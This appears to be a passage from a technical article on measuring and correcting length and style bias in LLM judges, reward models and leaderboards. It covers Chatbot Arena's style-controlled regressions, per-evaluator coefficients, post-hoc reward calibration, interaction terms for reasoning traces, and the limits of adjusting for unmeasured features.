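| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

With both controls, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially. The large drops of the two "mini" models are clearer.

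The approach remains in use. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a similar Bradley–Terry model with a relative-length term to compare training methods on the Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark. Sometimes an adjustment has almost no effect. *NoeVera* (2026) adjusted its graders' scores to a common length of 1,240 words, and the scores moved by less than 0.01 with no change in ranking. *NoeVera* also kept the unadjusted scores, which is worth copying because it lets others see how much the adjustment matters.

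### From ranking models to testing evaluators

Both regressions estimate the strength of the models that wrote the responses. In an evaluator test, the labels already say which response is better, and the unknown is how well each evaluator recognises it. The outcome therefore has to change from "A won" to "the evaluator picked the chosen response", and evaluators have to take the place of the response models:

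log-odds that evaluator *e* is right on pair *i* = *a*ₑ + *b*ₑ*d*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ

Here *a*ₑ is the evaluator's skill, *b*ₑ is that evaluator's response to the style difference *d*ᵢ, and *g*ᵢ is how easy the pair is. The adjusted score is the evaluator's average predicted accuracy with *d*ᵢ set to zero. For an LLM judge, a term for presentation order can be added in the same way.

Chatbot Arena's regression uses one set of style coefficients for all voters, but an evaluator test needs a separate coefficient *b*ₑ for each evaluator. If all evaluators judged the same pairs and shared one coefficient, the adjustment would leave their ranking unchanged, because every evaluator would get the same correction whether or not length influenced its judgments.

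Pair difficulty can be confused with length bias. Every evaluator sees the same two texts, so *d*ᵢ never changes within a pair. If each pair also has its own freely estimated *g*ᵢ, the regression cannot separate a length bias that all the evaluators share from the difficulty of the opposed pairs they fail on. It can then show that one evaluator favours length more than another, but not whether either has a length bias at all. AlpacaEval is less exposed to this problem because many models answer each instruction at different lengths. A test builder can estimate difficulty by subset instead of by pair, or measure it independently, for example by how often people get the pair right. A crossed design such as RM-Bench avoids much of the problem by comparing the same answers with their styles swapped.

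In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute present a general framework for using regression to study evaluators. They model scores or preferences using properties of the grader and the response, including the difference in token length. Their Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, and they warn that standard confidence intervals are often too narrow when data are limited. They demonstrate the method on simulated data, so their results do not show how large real judges' biases are.

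They also suggest deciding in advance which effects are too small to matter. A common convention for standardised effects treats anything between −0.18 and 0.18 on the log-odds scale as practically zero. Checking an effect against this range is more informative than a significance test, because a trivial bias can be significant in a huge set and a serious one can fail to reach significance in a small set.

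### Correcting the evaluator instead of the test

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the test alone and change the reward model's scores. They assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they take the average score *m* of all responses of about the same length, then subtract it:

corrected margin = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) − (*m*(length₁) − *m*(length₂))

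Suppose a 2,000-character response scores 2.0 and a 1,000-character one scores 1.7. If responses of those lengths average 1.5 and 0.9, subtracting the difference in averages from the difference in scores gives a corrected margin of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the shorter response wins. The preferred version estimates the averages by local regression, which fits a line around each length and gives nearby responses more weight. This version needs no labels or retraining.

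Calibration raised RewardBench scores by a mean of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. (The paper attributes that gain to local regression alone in its chart, but to a variant with an extra length penalty in its text.) The average correlation between length and reward, ignoring sign, fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A Llama 3 8B model trained with FsfairX's calibrated scores wrote shorter answers and had a length-controlled win rate of 51.4%, compared with 41.8% when trained with the original scores.

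This correction is useful if the developer plans to deploy it with the reward model. But the new RewardBench score measures the model and the correction together, so it doesn't show how well the original model recognises quality. The confound also remains in the test set, where it can affect the next evaluator's score.

The gain also depends on the test set. RewardBench's builders aimed for chosen responses no longer than the rejected ones, and subtracting 0.001 points per character raised scores there by 2.18 points on average. The same penalty could easily lower scores on Huang and colleagues' long-form benchmark, where chosen responses are longer in every subset.

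The method assumes that longer responses are no better on average, so it removes deserved reward when length is part of quality. Huang, Qiu and colleagues offer a constant that weakens the correction, but someone still has to decide how much of the length effect is legitimate. They also estimated the averages from the same 5,970 responses that they used for the test. Estimating them from separate responses would better show how the corrected model performs on new data.

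### When one length coefficient misleads

Using a single coefficient assumes that extra length has the same effect everywhere. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. They compared reasoning traces, the written steps before a final answer, from two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. One version had first learned to compare traces, and the other had standard training. In each of 600 pairs, the final answers were either both correct or both wrong. A Qwen3 judge that knew the reference answer voted eight times on each pair, and 247 pairs had a winner with at least five votes.

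When its trace was much longer, the first version won 20.0% of the pairs in which both answers were correct and 96.2% of those in which both were wrong. Li and colleagues attribute this reversal to what the traces contained. Much longer traces often wandered when the answers were correct. When the answers were wrong, the shorter trace often ended with "I don't know" or a forced one-line answer, while the longer one contained a real attempt.

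If the two kinds of pair were equally common, the longer trace would win 58% overall. A regression with one coefficient would find a weak preference for length and subtract it from every pair, although the judge's choices went strongly against length in one group and strongly with it in the other. Let *w* be 1 when both answers are wrong and 0 otherwise. An interaction term, *k*, allows the two effects to differ:

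log-odds that the first version's trace wins = *a* + *bd* + *cw* + *kdw*

The effect of length is then *b* for correct pairs and *b* + *k* for wrong ones. The exact size of the contrast is uncertain because the paper doesn't report how many traces in each group were much longer or define "much longer". Both percentages also concern one model's traces, so they mix the effect of length with the effect of which model wrote the trace.

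In an ordinary test pair, one response is right and the other wrong, but how length relates to correctness can depend on the kind of error. A wrong answer may be short because its author gave up or long because its author got lost. Fitting separate coefficients for each subset helps if the subsets separate such cases, but it leaves fewer pairs for each estimate.

The effect may not be linear either. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of which reasoning traces to keep, found that a cap of 10,000 to 12,000 words worked well, while much stricter caps quickly did harm. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used smoothed bands in its length adjustment because its researchers found it hard to choose a formula in advance.

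### Missing pairs and unmeasured features

If the chosen response is longer in all 100 pairs, the set contains no information about how the evaluator behaves when the chosen response is shorter. Reweighting cannot fix this because there are no such pairs to weight. A regression may still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating beyond the data.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for AlpacaEval, which doesn't check whether a model has written both longer and shorter answers than the baseline. One model in the paper wrote answers averaging 1,883 characters longer than those of the model it started from. The researchers warn that its length-controlled win rate may be inaccurate and suggest prompting such a model for shorter answers. Researchers testing an evaluator can similarly collect opposed pairs, as Chen and colleagues did for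 M-JudgeBench by including both long and short correct answers.

Adjustment also can't remove the effect of a feature that nobody measured. Chatbot Arena's first regression had no term for tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji counts and levels of sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also controls for loading time, which affects a user's experience but isn't visible in the text. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that something unmeasured, such as an explanation of the reasoning, may make an answer both longer and better. In that case, the length coefficient includes part of the explanation's benefit, and the adjustment removes that part from the score.

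If one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, there are no pairs with the authorship reversed, so the score cannot be adjusted for authorship directly. Even after controlling for length and Markdown, the models' other habits would still affect the score, so the builder needs new responses.
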